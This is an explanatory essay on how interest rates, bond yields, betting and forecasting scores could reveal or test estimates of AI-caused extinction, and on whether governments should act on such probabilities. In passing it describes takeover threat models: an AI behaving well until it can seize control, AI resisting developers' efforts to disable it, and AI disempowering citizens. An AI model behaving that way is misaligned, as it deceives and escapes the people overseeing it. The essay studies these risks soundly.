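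With 1.8% growth, σ at 1 and no risk of extinction, the real rate is 1 + 1.8, or 2.8%. Now add a 10% risk of extinction over ten years, which is about 1.05% a year. The rate becomes

1 + 1.05 + 1.8 = 3.85%.

A lender who used to get $102.80 back on a $100 loan now has a 1.05% chance of dying before she is repaid. To receive the same amount on average, she needs a repayment of 102.80 ÷ 0.9895, or about $103.90.

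| Forecast, spread evenly | Added to the real rate |
|---|---|
| 3% by 2100 (Metaculus, for AI) | 0.04 points |
| 10% within ten years (Hubinger) | 1.05 points |
| 50% within ten years | 6.7 points |

A high rate wouldn't show which future investors expected. If they expected growth of 2.85% instead of 1.8%, the rate would rise by the same 1.05 points as under Hubinger's forecast. Chow and colleagues built a model in which advanced AI either kills everyone or raises growth to 30% a year. Raising the chance that it kills everyone from 0% to 100% raises the thirty-year rate only from 5.8% to 6.3%. Even a perfectly informed bond market could therefore help predict whether something enormous is coming, but would be almost no help in predicting whether AI development ends well.

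The formula also depends on the catastrophe being total. A disaster that leaves survivors can lower rates, because people who fear hard times save more. Abundance might not raise rates either. *Transformative AI, existential risk, and asset pricing* (2023), the three researchers' academic version, notes that if AI leads to wonderful new products, money could stay as valuable to rich people as it is now. For example, someone who expects to buy a treatment for ageing in 2045 has a good reason to save for it.

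### What low rates ruled out

Chow and colleagues tested the link between real interest rates and growth using bonds whose payments rise with inflation, so that their yields are real interest rates. They compared yields in the US, the UK, Australia and Canada, going back to 1985 at the earliest, with economic growth over the following 10 to 20 years. Higher rates tended to come before faster growth, but the evidence is weaker than the graphs suggest because the periods overlap and the four economies tend to grow together. Their academic version adds professional forecasts from 89 countries and finds the same relationship. Earlier studies, most of which used short-term rates or cruder estimates of expected inflation, had found a weak or negative relationship.

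Nobody has a comparable record for extinction risk. The best evidence the three found comes from studies of individuals. When a new AIDS treatment lengthened lives in Malawi, people saved more and spent more on education. People who learned early that they carried the gene for Huntington's disease, which shortens life to around 60 years, were 30 percentage points less likely to finish college. Both groups were responding to a treatment or a diagnosis, so the studies can't show how savers respond to a danger that experts dispute.

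Chow and colleagues then asked how high interest rates should be if investors believed various forecasts of transformative AI. They assumed a 15% chance that AI would kill everyone and an 85% chance that it would bring growth of 30% a year.

| Chance of transformative AI | Predicted rise in the thirty-year real rate |
|---|---|
| 10% by 2043 | 0.5 points |
| 20% by 2043 | 1.1 points |
| 45% by 2043 | About 3 points |
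| 50% by 2032 | 6.5 points |
| 50% by 2027 | 13 points |

The actual thirty-year real rate in the US was 1.6% at the end of 2022, and no real rate in their data had ever passed 5%. They concluded that markets were "decisively rejecting" the arrival of transformative AI within ten years. In their view, either transformative AI was further away than that, or investors were badly wrong and anyone who knew better could make a lot of money.

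The low rates are good evidence that investors did not believe in a 50% chance by 2027. They are much weaker evidence about forecasts like Hubinger's. With no AI, the model predicts a rate of 2.8%, which is 1.2 percentage points too high, and that error is larger than the effect of a 10% risk over ten years. The thirty-year rate also rose by two points during 2022, which the three researchers attribute mostly to inflation, the war in Ukraine and central banks. An extra point due to extinction risk would be very hard to detect among movements like these.

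*Divergent*, a newsletter from the asset manager Robeco, cites a February 2026 poll in which nearly 60% of economists expected AI to have a negligible effect on the neutral real interest rate, the rate that neither stimulates nor slows the economy. Christensen and Rudebusch (2026) report that Federal Reserve policymakers are also debating the question.

### Yields around thirty AI releases

Interest rates depend on much besides AI, so it may be better to watch how they move when news about AI arrives. Andrews and Farboodi did this with US government bonds in *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?* (2025). Their July 2026 revision covers 30 dates between November 2022 and December 2025 on which OpenAI, Anthropic, Google or xAI released a major model.

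If a new model persuades investors that AI will soon transform or end the world, yields should rise. They fell, by more than 0.1 percentage points on average at some maturities, and stayed lower for about six weeks. (A bond's price moves in the opposite direction to its yield, so prices rose. MIT Sloan's summary of the earlier results says they fell.)

Yields move all the time, so Andrews and Farboodi repeated the calculation with 5,000 sets of random dates from the same years. In the window from 15 trading days before each release to 15 after, a fall as striking as the real one would occur by chance about 4% of the time, after a correction for testing many bonds. With 30 days on each side, the figure was 13%, which is weak evidence.

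They also divided the releases by whether Metaculus's forecast date for the arrival of general AI moved earlier or later. It moved earlier around the time of 17 releases and later around the time of 13. The fall in yields was concentrated around the 17, where it passed the random-date test over both periods. Dropping any single release made little difference, which matters because the releases of March 2023 came just after Silicon Valley Bank collapsed.

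The fall is hard to interpret. In a simple model with σ at 2, the average release either lowered investors' forecast of annual growth by about 0.05 percentage points or lowered their estimate of the yearly chance of an extreme outcome by about 0.1 percentage points. An extreme outcome is one that makes saving pointless, either extinction or unlimited abundance.

If each new model reassured investors that AI wouldn't kill them, the reductions in the yearly chance they gave to extinction would add up to 2.9 percentage points over 30 releases. That chance can't fall below zero, so they would have had to start in November 2022 with at least 2.9% a year, or about 26% over a decade. That is hard to reconcile with a thirty-year real rate of 1.6%. Andrews and Farboodi have another reason to doubt that reassurance fully explains the market moves. Extinction would make ordinary and inflation-linked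 bonds equally worthless, so a change in its probability should move both prices in proportion. But around the releases, the price of long-dated ordinary bonds shifted relative to inflation-linked ones.

Some explanations fit with optimism about growth. AI could make shareholders richer while making other people worry more about their wages and buy safe bonds. Marginal Revolution's *AGI Could Lower Interest Rates* (2026) quotes the summary of such a model by Caleb Maresca, in which growth jumps from 2% to 11% while the rate on safe loans falls to near zero. In Maresca's earlier model (2025), expecting transformative AI instead pushes rates up, because households compete for wealth before it arrives. Rich people could also save most of their gains from AI and lend them out. Or faster growth could make the US government more likely to repay its debts, though the price of insurance against its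 default hardly moved around the releases.

Daniel Björkegren also found, in *Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI* (2025), that yields fall around the release of models whose weights companies keep private but rise around the release of open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. The speed of AI progress alone doesn't explain this difference.

Marginal Revolution's *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?* (September 2025) answered the question in the study's title with "No". The study's 2026 revision concludes that investors do take the possibility seriously, even though yields fell in both versions. The newer conclusion is reasonable if it means only that AI news seems to matter to people who buy government bonds. The fall in yields does not support the idea that they are growing more afraid of extinction.

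The data end nine months before Coxon's warning, but the Ramsey rule can be used to estimate how large a reaction to expect. If investors had gone from ignoring the risk of extinction to accepting Hubinger's 10% estimate, ten-year real yields should have risen by about one percentage point, roughly ten times the typical movement around a release.

### Cowen's challenge

Tyler Cowen, an economist at George Mason University, has repeatedly asked why people who fear AI don't bet against the stock market. In Marginal Revolution's *Mistakes in financial economics* (2026), he suggests spending $5,000 or $10,000 a year on put options. A put is the right to sell shares at a fixed price until a fixed date. If that price is far below today's, the put is cheap and pays out only in a crash. Cowen thinks most AI disasters would begin with great alarm, when pessimists could sell their puts at a profit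 "well before everyone dies". He suspects people who won't buy puts don't really expect things to go so badly.

Puts are a weaker test of belief than he suggests. Suppose a pessimist pays $5,000 a year for puts that would be worth $100,000 in a crash. She needs a 5% yearly chance of a crash to break even. Suppose she also shares Hubinger's 10% forecast and thinks half of all AI catastrophes would frighten investors early enough for her to sell. The risk of catastrophe then adds about half a percentage point to her estimate of the yearly chance of a payout, which is worth about $500. The other $4,500 of expected value would have to come from ordinary crashes and false alarms. A payout before an AI catastrophe may also leave her only months to spend the money.

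The journalist Tom Chivers, whom Cowen quotes, gives a different reason for not betting against shares. He expects AI to boost the economy enormously, so the bet would probably lose, and in the unlikely event that AI kills everyone, winning would be pointless. Yglesias (2026), in *The economy could survive a downtick in A.I.*, says the investment advice he hears from people worried about AI is mostly to buy. They recommended shares in the chipmaker Nvidia, and some recommend options that pay off if the whole market soars. He argues that, for an investor, the opposite view is that AI is a bubble.

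Cowen replies that buying shares proves little, because people with no opinion about AI also earn a normal return on them. The blog Strange Loop Canon similarly argues that buying Nvidia shares was a bet that AI would be big, and did not test the belief that AI would be deadly. But a concentrated bet on AI is risky. Cowen reports that Situational Awareness, a hedge fund focused on AI, lost $35 billion in two weeks in July 2026.

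Chivers and Yglesias have a good defence of people who don't bet against shares, but it doesn't cover bonds. If AI is likely to bring a huge boom and might bring extinction, real rates should rise in anticipation of either. Chow and colleagues therefore recommend betting against long-term government bonds. They describe a fund of inflation-linked bonds that would lose about 60% of its value if long-term rates rose by three percentage points, and anyone who had bet against it would profit. Christiano has written that he bet against thirty-year bonds. Such a bet suits the pessimists' beliefs much better than put options on shares do, although it would on average have lost money in the weeks around AI releases.

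### What a rising share price can hide

If AI shares would soar until the end, a booming stock market is no evidence that the end isn't coming. Suppose a share will pay $5 next year, investors expect its dividends to grow by 2% a year, and they want a 7% return. It is worth

5 ÷ (0.07 − 0.02) = $100.

If investors add Hubinger's 1.05% yearly risk of extinction, they will want a return of 8.05%, and the price will drop to about $83. But if they also come to expect dividends to grow about one point faster, at 3.05%, the price will return to $100, and anyone watching only the price would miss both changes. Chow and colleagues add that a boom could itself lower share prices, because it raises the interest rate investors could earn elsewhere.

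Share prices and company spending are more useful as evidence of how important investors expect AI to be. *Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely* (2023) argued that if investors expected transformative AGI, shares in its suppliers would be expensive and shares in companies it could replace would be cheap. Part of that pattern appeared in early 2026, when, according to Robeco, shares in financial services, freight logistics and data providers fell sharply because investors feared AI would disrupt them. Wachter and Wachter (2026) look at spending instead in *What Investment Data Implies about the AI Transition*. The five largest American technology companies invested $380 billion in 2025 and were expected to invest about twice that in 2026. Spending that much would risk bankruptcy unless their profits grew to match, so the companies are evidently betting on very rapid growth. They would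 make the same investments whether they thought the risk of extinction was zero or 5%, because having built too many data centres would leave them no worse off if everyone died.

### Have investors considered the question?

A commenter on Chow and colleagues' post called the whole argument a trap. He wrote that prices combine traders' thoughts, and that most traders' heads "don't contain any probability for transformative AI at all". Others replied that with so much money at stake, somebody would have looked into it.

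The complaint was stronger in 2023, before AI came to dominate the financial news. But a trader can spend all day on AI companies without estimating the chance of extinction, and those who do estimate it may be unable to act on their estimate. Another commenter pointed out that the trading firm Jane Street, where many people read LessWrong, doesn't make bets on interest rates that could take years to pay off.

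The commenters also argued about how markets responded to Covid. American share prices began to crash on 20 February 2020, although some people on forums like LessWrong had been preparing for a pandemic since January. One commenter took this as proof that investors are slow to anticipate unprecedented events. Another noted that 21 February was the first day on which at least three countries outside China each reported ten or more new cases, and thought investors had sensibly waited for evidence that the virus was spreading. On either account, prices moved only when the danger was visible. Investors in 2020 could also expect to live to spend their profits, which they might not expect in an AI catastrophe.

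If investors haven't thought about extinction, calm markets are not evidence that the risk is low. But pessimists still have to answer Cowen's challenge, because a trader can profit from a risk that everyone else has overlooked. To justify declining the trade, a pessimist has to believe that other investors won't notice the danger until it is too late to profit. The blog Strange Loop Canon at first doubts this defence, but comes to accept it for people who expect doom to arrive without warning, and concludes that no bet is available to them.

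The same reasoning limits what calm markets can show about a sudden catastrophe. Traders who foresaw one would have no profitable way to push prices towards their view. They could stop saving and borrow what they can, but a few thousand people doing that would barely affect a market worth trillions. Interest rates would rise only if savers in general expected the catastrophe, and surveys can measure public belief more directly. Informed traders could expect to profit from foreseeing a slow catastrophe with years of visible warning, so calm markets are some evidence against that kind, provided the traders have considered it.

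## Can these forecasts be tested?

Market prices show at most what investors believe. People normally test a belief about the future by comparing it with what happened.

A scoring rule is a formula that grades a probability forecast once the outcome is clear. The best known is the Brier score:

(p − o)²

Here p is the probability someone gave, and o is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Lower scores are better. A forecaster who gives rain a 70% chance scores 0.09 if it rains and 0.49 if it stays dry, while one who says 50% scores 0.25 either way. A single score depends heavily on luck, so graders average scores over many questions.

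Honesty is the best policy under this rule. Someone who believes that the chance of rain is q, and enters p, can expect a score of

q × (1 − p)² + (1 − q) × p²,

which is lowest when p equals q.

### What another quiet decade would show

In XPT, the 2022 tournament, the median superforecaster gave an AI-caused global catastrophe by 2030 a 0.01% chance, and the median AI expert gave it 0.35%. If no such catastrophe happens, their Brier scores will be 0.00000001 and 0.00001225. Both scores are almost perfect, so they won't help in choosing between the two forecasts.

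A more sensitive method is to ask how probable each forecast made the actual outcome, and divide one answer by the other. The superforecasters gave 99.99% to there being no catastrophe and the experts gave 99.65%, so the evidence would favour the superforecasters by a factor of

0.9999 ÷ 0.9965 ≈ 1.003.

Someone who had trusted the two groups equally should then lean towards the superforecasters by 50.1% to 49.9%. Reaching odds of 2 to 1 would require about 200 independent results like this one, each of which takes eight years.

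The table gives the same calculation for other pairs of forecasts.

| Two forecasts of one event | If it doesn't happen, evidence favours the lower by | If it happens, evidence favours the higher by |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01% and 0.35% | 1.003 | 35 |
| 0.1% and 10% | 1.11 | 100 |
| 1% and 50% | 1.98 | 50 |
| 1% and 90% | 9.9 | 90 |

Survival counts against people who were nearly sure of an early disaster. Colbourn thought he had only about an even chance of having to repay Grilo at the end of 2027. If humanity is still here then, the evidence will favour someone who said 1% over him by a factor of about two. A single toss that lands heads is equally strong evidence that a coin has two heads rather than being fair. A safe decade would barely count against Hubinger's 10%.

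### Nobody grades a lost world

Harford observes that the standard way to check a forecast is to set a deadline and wait, and that this isn't "wholly satisfactory" when the forecast is that everyone will die. If extinction leaves nobody to grade the forecast, the expected Brier score loses its first term and only (1 − q) × p² remains. This is lowest, and therefore best, when p is zero, whatever the forecaster believes.

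If a hundred planets each faced a 50% risk of extinction, about fifty would have no one left to score the forecasts. On each surviving planet, a pessimist who had said 50% would score worse than an optimist who had said 1%, even though the pessimist was exactly right about the risk.

The 10% threshold for a global catastrophe avoids this problem because most people would survive such an event and someone could eventually check the forecasts. Forecasts of extinction or permanent loss of human control can only be tested indirectly, through questions that resolve while people are still around to see the answers.

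### How XPT's forecasters did on AI

XPT included some questions of this kind, and in September 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute published an assessment of how accurate the near-term forecasts had been. Superforecasters and experts had both underestimated AI progress. According to the institute, superforecasters gave AI a 2.3% chance of reaching gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and experts gave it 8.6%, which is close to Christiano's estimate in his bet with Yudkowsky.

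Those forecasts earn Brier scores of 0.95 and 0.84, far worse than the 0.25 someone would get by answering 50% to every question. By the other method, the result favours the experts by a factor of about 3.7 (8.6 ÷ 2.3). The medal is stronger evidence for telling the two groups apart than nearly 400 periods like the one to 2030 would be, if all of them passed without a catastrophe.

Forecasters underestimated AI progress beyond the olympiad too. According to a machine-written summary in Longterm Wiki's *Forecasting Research Institute*, superforecasters gave an average probability of 9.7% to the AI progress that occurred. Experts did better, though still not well, at 24.6%. This comparison covers only AI, and superforecasters who do worse than experts on mathematics benchmarks could still do better at predicting wars.

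The group that forecast AI progress more accurately also saw more danger. This doesn't show that accurate forecasters are more worried in general, because there were only two groups, and they also differed in profession, training and social circle. A fairer test would compare experts within each group, to see whether those who came closest on AI progress gave higher or lower risk estimates than their colleagues. The association that Hadshar reports between high scores and low risk estimates doesn't answer this question, because those scores were for predicting other people's opinions.

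Another test involves people who are openly alarmed about AI. In 2025, 413 people entered an AI Digest survey to forecast that year's AI progress. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* explains that about half the questions were on benchmarks related to AI research and the rest on real-world effects, such as revenue, public opinion and cyberattacks. The entrants included staff of the AI Futures Project, which is known for a scenario in which AI takes over AI research and progress accelerates sharply. Its *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026* reports that Jonas Vollmer came 10th, Thomas Larsen 16th and Daniel Kokotajlo 41st.

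Those good results make it hard to dismiss people worried about AI as bad forecasters in general. But the results cover only the staff who agreed to have their names published, and people with similar views made up much of the competition. The three also did worst where they overestimated progress, Vollmer on a programming benchmark and the other two on a test of AI research skills.

### From capabilities to catastrophe

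If experts are better at predicting what AI will be able to do, how much more should we trust their forecasts of whether it will kill people?

XPT's teams wrote down their arguments about AI risk, and Hadshar sorts them into six disputes: whether sufficiently advanced AI will arrive in time, whether it would have the means to kill everyone, whether it would have a reason to, whether it would emerge suddenly, whether its goals would conflict with ours, and whether people would put it in charge of important systems. An olympiad medal is evidence about the arrival of advanced AI and perhaps about the suddenness. It is no evidence on whether, as some sceptics argued, an AI would gain little from hunting down the millions of people who live in remote places.

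Carlsmith's six steps give a rough estimate of how much AI progress alone would change his forecast. He gave a 65% chance to the first step, that building dangerous systems becomes possible and affordable by 2070. If AI progress made that step certain and changed nothing else, his original 5.1% would rise to 5.1 ÷ 0.65, or about 7.9%. All remaining disagreement would be about the other five steps. The sceptics in the Institute's 2023 project already gave powerful AI by 2100 a 90% chance, so by the same reasoning their forecasts would change even less.

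A better argument for giving the experts more credit begins with Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, which suggests that superforecasters' usual reliance on base rates may work worse in AI than reasoning from a big idea, such as scaling laws, the regular patterns by which models improve as developers use more computing power and data. Superforecasters also use base rates when they give catastrophe a low probability, so the method's failure on AI progress is a reason to doubt it on catastrophe too.

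That argument has some merit, but researchers had measured scaling laws before anyone extrapolated them, and there is no comparable data on attempted AI takeovers. The case for doom rests on a separate theory about how goals lead to power-seeking, which the evidence for scaling laws doesn't support.

The forecasters' errors may also be weaker evidence than they seem. AI's abilities tend to improve together, so someone who misjudges the general pace will get many questions wrong at once. Some experts told Astral Codex Ten that the errors from 2022 to 2026 should perhaps count as one large mistake rather than dozens of separate ones.

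Another problem is how far ahead these forecasts look. A 2015 study by Barbara Mellers and colleagues, cited in Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters*, found that superforecasters could tell what would happen 300 days ahead as reliably as ordinary forecasters could 60 days ahead. Three hundred days is about 1% of the time left until 2100. A writer at Astral Codex Ten knows of only one encouraging study of forecasts over a much longer period, 25 years.

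### Finding a question worth asking

Instead of waiting to see whether the catastrophe happens, people can look for an earlier event that should change how likely they think it is. *Conditional Trees* (McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2024) develops a procedure for finding such events. A conditional tree is a diagram that splits according to whether some event happens, with a separate forecast of the final outcome at the end of each branch.

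The researchers interviewed 21 experts on AI and existential risk and three superforecasters. They asked each person how likely AI was to reduce humanity to fewer than 5,000 people before 2100, and then which plausible events would considerably change that estimate. They turned the answers into 75 questions with precise rules for settling them. Eight superforecasters then estimated how likely each event was and how likely they would consider extinction if it did or didn't happen.

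One of the highest-scoring questions is about an "administrative disempowerment warning shot". The answer is yes if AI systems in some country do any of the following by 2030:

- freeze assets for over a year, affecting at least 1% of the population or 0.5% of GDP
- prevent at least 5% of voting-age citizens from taking part in a national election
- restrict the movement of more than 3% of residents for three months or longer
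- limit internet access for more than 10% of the population for three months or longer
- legally restrict more than 5% of citizens' access to certain housing or jobs for a year or longer

With invented numbers, suppose a forecaster gives extinction from AI a 2% chance and this event a 10% chance. Her extinction estimate would rise to 8% if the event happened and fall to about 1.33% if it didn't. The average of those two estimates, weighted by the chance of each outcome, is still 2%.

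The Brier score offers one way to measure what the answer is worth to her. By her own lights, her expected score on extinction is 0.02 × 0.98, or 0.0196, if she learns nothing. Once she knows the answer to the warning-shot question, it falls on average to 0.0192. An oracle who told her whether extinction would happen would bring it to zero, so the question is worth about 2% of an oracle. (This ignores the difficulty that nobody would be left to calculate the score.)

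An event that would raise her estimate from 2% to 50%, but has only a one in a thousand chance of happening, is worth about 1.2% as much as an oracle, which is less than the warning shot is worth.

McCaslin and colleagues also express their results as a percentage of the most that any question could be worth. These were some of the averages for the eight superforecasters:

| Question | Where it came from | Share of the maximum |
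|---|---|---|
| Does AI cause deaths on a large scale, with an ineffectual response? | Interviews | 6.34% |
| Is there an administrative disempowerment warning shot? | Interviews | 3.55% |
| How much revenue does deep learning bring in? | Interviews | 1.68% |
| Does AI pass the Turing test, in a long-running bet? | Forecasting platform | 0.27% |
| Do machines match human intelligence? | Forecasting platform | 0.14% |
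| Do governments or others restrict computing power? | Forecasting platform | 0.13% |

Among questions that close by 2030, those from the interviews were on average nine times as informative as the most popular AI questions on two forecasting platforms. Among questions closing between 2050 and 2070, they were on average eleven times as informative, though that difference could be due to chance. The popular questions were never meant to help settle other questions; people forecast when machines will match human intelligence, for example, because they want to know the answer itself.

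The study had only eight forecasters, and they answered difficult questions quickly. All eight were fairly sceptical about AI risk, while the experts were all highly concerned, so the study can't separate the effect of forecasting skill from that of prior opinion. The warning-shot question did well with both groups, which makes it more useful than most.

A question can score well and still leave room for argument. If a government used obedient software to keep its opponents from voting, the answer might be yes, though some people would blame the government rather than the AI. Another question, on power-seeking, is defined more narrowly. Its list of alarming behaviour includes hacking, but a hack like the one on the servers of the AI platform Hugging Face in 2026 would not be enough by itself. Developers would also need to have been forced to try to disable or destroy the AI, at a cost of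 more than $5 million.

Any such answer can prove only a limited amount. If the warning shot comes, the forecaster can score the 10% she gave it, but her 8% for extinction after a warning shot would still be an untested judgement, like the 2% she started with. McCaslin and colleagues suggest checking, as questions close from 2030 onwards, whether people change their minds in the way they said they would, which would at least show whether they meant what they said.

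### Machines that forecast disasters

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Automated AI Risk Outlook (AIRO)* (2026) has AI models make the forecasts instead. It uses the four models that score highest on an index of general capability, with no more than one from each family. At the launch in September 2026, these were GPT-6 Astra, Fable 5.1, Opus 5 and GPT-5.5 Pro. Each model searches the web and submits its probabilities with a short explanation and its main sources. AIRO publishes the median of the four forecasts and repeats the process every week.

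The Forecasting Research Institute gives these probabilities of a global catastrophe for 10 September 2026, with LEAP experts' forecasts from that spring for comparison.

| | AIRO, caused by AI | LEAP experts, caused by AI | AIRO, any cause | LEAP experts, any cause |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Within 12 months | 0.01% | – | 0.04% | – |
| By 2030 | 0.47% | 0.3% | 1.1% | – |
| By 2050 | 6% | 2% | 8.5% | 4.2% |
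| By 2100 | 12.3% | 5% | 19% | 10% |

The 6% for 2050 is higher than the "less than 5 per cent" in Harford's column, but his figure may come from a later weekly run. The models' forecasts of the risk are higher than the human experts' at every date, and three times as high for 2050. The models' forecasts for 2050 also varied, with Opus 5 giving 1.5% and GPT-6 Astra 7.5%. The median of the four is 6%, so the other two must both have given at least 4.5%, well above Opus 5.

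AIRO's advantage is the number of forecasts it can produce. Models can answer many questions without fatigue, so the Institute can ask about disasters of many sizes over periods from six months to the end of the century. Some of these forecasts will close soon enough to grade. By the time the 2030 forecasts close, however, newer models will almost certainly have replaced the four that made them, so any good record would belong to models no longer used for this forecasting.

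The models also forecast how risk depends on progress. Their forecast for the best score on the capability index was 176 by March 2027. When each model assumed a higher score, one it gave a 25% chance of being beaten, its forecast of an AI catastrophe by 2030 rose by a factor of about 1.42, which would take 0.47% to roughly 0.67%. But this is a conditional question, and AI forecasters did significantly worse on those than on ordinary questions when the Institute tested them in about 2025, according to Astral Codex Ten.

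### How good are the machines?

AI forecasters have improved quickly. The Forecasting Research Institute measures them with ForecastBench, which asks about events whose outcomes nobody knows yet. Some questions come from prediction markets and others from databases of things like share prices and armed conflicts, according to Epoch AI. *How well can large language models predict the future?* (Bastani, Kučinskas and Karger, October 2025) found that superforecasters were still modestly ahead of the best model, which had a Brier score of 0.101. By July 2026 the gap had probably closed, according to the Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*.

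Forecasting contests provide similar evidence. In the spring 2026 Metaculus Cup, a tournament of about fifty questions on current events, humans took the top two places and an AI came third. Astral Codex Ten reported that Metaculus forecasters then gave a 15% chance that an AI would win the summer round. An AI won it on 5 September, and others came second and fifth, so a group of good forecasters had again underestimated AI, this time in its ability to forecast.

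Several critics think the claim of parity goes too far. Good Judgment objects in *Not So Fast* that the human scores date from July 2024, when the superforecasters worked largely alone and hardly updated their answers, while the models keep improving. The company sells superforecasters' predictions, so it has an interest in the matter. Telling the Future's *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026), by a forecaster who works with one of the AI companies, calls the recent tournament successes "more like exhibition results". *AI forecasting in 2026* notes that professional forecasters still led individual bots on Metaculus's leaderboard.

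A more important criticism for forecasts of catastrophe is that ForecastBench gives forecasters the current market price on market questions. Dominus (2026), in *The copier line*, counted 527 forecasters on the benchmark by August and found none that reliably beat that price, after allowing for the number of tests. A system can therefore do very well on those questions by staying close to the market price. No market has a meaningful price for human extinction, so a system forecasting extinction has no comparable price to copy.

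On ordinary questions about the next few months, the best AI systems and the best people are now too close in accuracy to rank with confidence. AIRO's headline questions are long-range, without precedent, and about AI, each of which is a reason for caution. According to Astral Codex Ten, AI forecasters have underestimated AI progress just as human ones have. Telling a model to adopt the outlook of people who expect rapid progress doesn't fix this, because the model raises all its estimates without working out what would follow.

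One experiment avoids the problem of having only one history. Researchers at the Institute are testing AI forecasters on Freeciv, a strategy game in which players build civilisations. They can load a saved game, change one thing and replay it as many times as they like. If a model forecasts a 10% chance that a civilisation will collapse, the researchers can count how many replays end that way, and a collapse in the game doesn't stop them from scoring the forecast. It is still unclear how much a model's skill at forecasting a game with fixed rules reveals about its skill at forecasting the real world, where the rules aren't fixed.

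### Are small harms a guide to large ones?

AIRO also covers harms well short of catastrophe, including those caused by cyberattacks, human-caused epidemics, and AI acting against its users' intentions. Harford hopes these smaller harms will be a guide to the larger ones.

These forecasts are hard to test partly because they count money as well as lives. One of AIRO's thresholds is 100,000 deaths or $220 billion in damage, which equates one death with $2.2 million. In MIT's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence*, experts gave 18 of 24 risks more than a 10% chance of a catastrophic outcome, defined as either a million deaths or $100 billion in damage, or $100,000 per death. A cyberattack that shut down banks for a month could pass both thresholds without killing anyone. That would be good evidence that AI can do expensive damage, but not that it can kill a tenth of humanity.

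Smaller harms may not show which side is right either. LEAP's superforecasters gave a 70% chance of a smaller AI disaster by 2050, and its experts gave 62%. If one happens by then, the evidence will favour the superforecasters by a factor of only 1.13, and if none does, it will favour the experts by a factor of 1.27.

Even with a good count of deadly AI accidents, estimating the chance of a far larger disaster takes a lot of extrapolation. Suppose that any AI disaster with at least 1,000 deaths has a one in two chance of reaching 10,000, and that the same chance applies to each further tenfold increase. Getting from 1,000 to 800 million deaths takes about 5.9 such steps, so the chance of reaching that total is 0.5^5.9, or 1.7%. If the chance at each step is one in three, the result is 0.15%, about eleven times lower. After twenty disasters of at least 1,000 deaths, we would expect ten to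 have passed 10,000 in the first case and about seven in the second. Luck could easily hide that difference, and a larger sample would require more disasters.

The extrapolation also assumes that large disasters are small ones that escalated. That may be roughly true of accidents in power grids or hospitals. The scenario that worries Yudkowsky is different, because a system capable of taking over would have good reason to behave well until it could succeed, so it might cause no small disasters beforehand.

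## Should governments act on these probabilities?

Governments have to decide whether to restrict AI, and people on every side of the argument quote p(doom) estimates to them, but nobody can check a forecaster's record on human extinction. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (2024) that governments should disregard these estimates. They republished the piece in October 2026, when p(doom) was getting more attention than ever.

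### Frequencies, theory and judgement

Narayanan and Kapoor think nobody should believe an estimate of p(doom) without evidence, just as nobody would believe them if they announced, without evidence, an 80% chance that aliens would land on Earth within ten years. A forecaster could try to persuade a sceptic with past frequencies, a tested theory or personal judgement, but they argue that none of these works for extinction from AI.

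Insurers estimate a driver's risk from the accidents of similar drivers, and the estimate might vary by 20% depending on who counts as similar. For AI, people have suggested comparisons with extinct animals, the industrial revolution and deadly accidents. Narayanan and Kapoor reply that these comparisons provide no evidence about whether anyone can build a superintelligence or would lose control of it. Counting the deaths AI has already caused wouldn't help much either. In *Eight reasons that existential risk estimates are so uncertain*, the blogger titotal notes that there are too few for a good trend line, and that the trend would describe today's technology rather than the future systems people worry about.

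Astronomers can use theory to estimate the chance of an asteroid ending civilisation, even though they have never seen it happen. They have recorded thousands of small impacts and know how the frequency falls as the size rises. Data from nuclear tests help them work out how big an impact would darken the sky for long enough to ruin the world's harvests. The nearest equivalent for AI is a set of models that assume a machine needs about as much computation as a human brain to match one. That assumption is much less certain than the ones about asteroids, and the models don't cover loss of control.

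The remaining basis for these probabilities is judgement, which can deserve trust when the forecaster has a good record on similar questions. Nobody has such a record for extinction, and exaggerating tiny risks barely worsens a forecaster's score. In the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT), the middle half of the AI experts' estimates for extinction by 2100 ranged from 0.25% to 12%, while three-quarters of the superforecasters gave 1% or less. Narayanan and Kapoor read the participants' written reasons and found the kind of speculation anyone might offer, such as the idea that AI might accidentally kill everyone by cooling the planet to make computers run faster.

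They also object on political grounds that a government that limits what people may do owes them an explanation that doesn't rely on a controversial belief reasonable people can reject. A ban on releasing open AI models, for example, would hurt people and companies who stand to benefit from them, and they aren't obliged to accept a forecasting panel's estimate of 3% as a reason.

This argument counts strongly against any rule that rests only on a survey median. It gives less support to leaving developers alone, because building a superintelligence also imposes on people who reasonably reject the belief that it is safe. Narayanan and Kapoor put the burden of proof on whoever wants restrictions, but someone who thinks the developers are the ones imposing on others would put it on the developers.

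Narayanan and Kapoor suspect that the published estimates are too high as well. Besides the selection effects among AI experts, they note that a high p(doom) can signal commitment to the cause in AI safety circles. Some scoring rules also push estimates up. Suppose a forecaster thinks the true risk is equally likely to be 0.01% or 1%. Her best answer is the average, 0.505%, which is about fifty times the lower figure. These suspicions are reasonable, but Narayanan and Kapoor deliberately set aside reasons for underestimation, such as the incentive for Metaculus users to enter low numbers.

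They advised anyone who still wanted to use the forecasts to prefer the superforecasters' to the AI experts'. That advice now looks poor, because the experts have since proved better than the superforecasters at predicting AI progress, though still not good at it.

### What they would do instead

In a preface to the republished essay, Narayanan and Kapoor say they want policymakers to understand that nobody has validated the method behind the probabilities that AI safety advocates quote. They don't expect the advocates to stop quoting them. They also don't accuse forecasters of trying to mislead anyone or object to forecasting in general, and Narayanan advises the LEAP expert panel, which he considers extremely valuable.

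Narayanan and Kapoor see a use for forecasts of AI's capabilities and economic effects, provided the questions are meaningful. In 2024, Metaculus users gave a 96% chance that machines would match human intelligence by 2040. Narayanan and Kapoor agreed with the forecast but thought it nearly useless for policy, because the question defined intelligence by performance on graduate exams.

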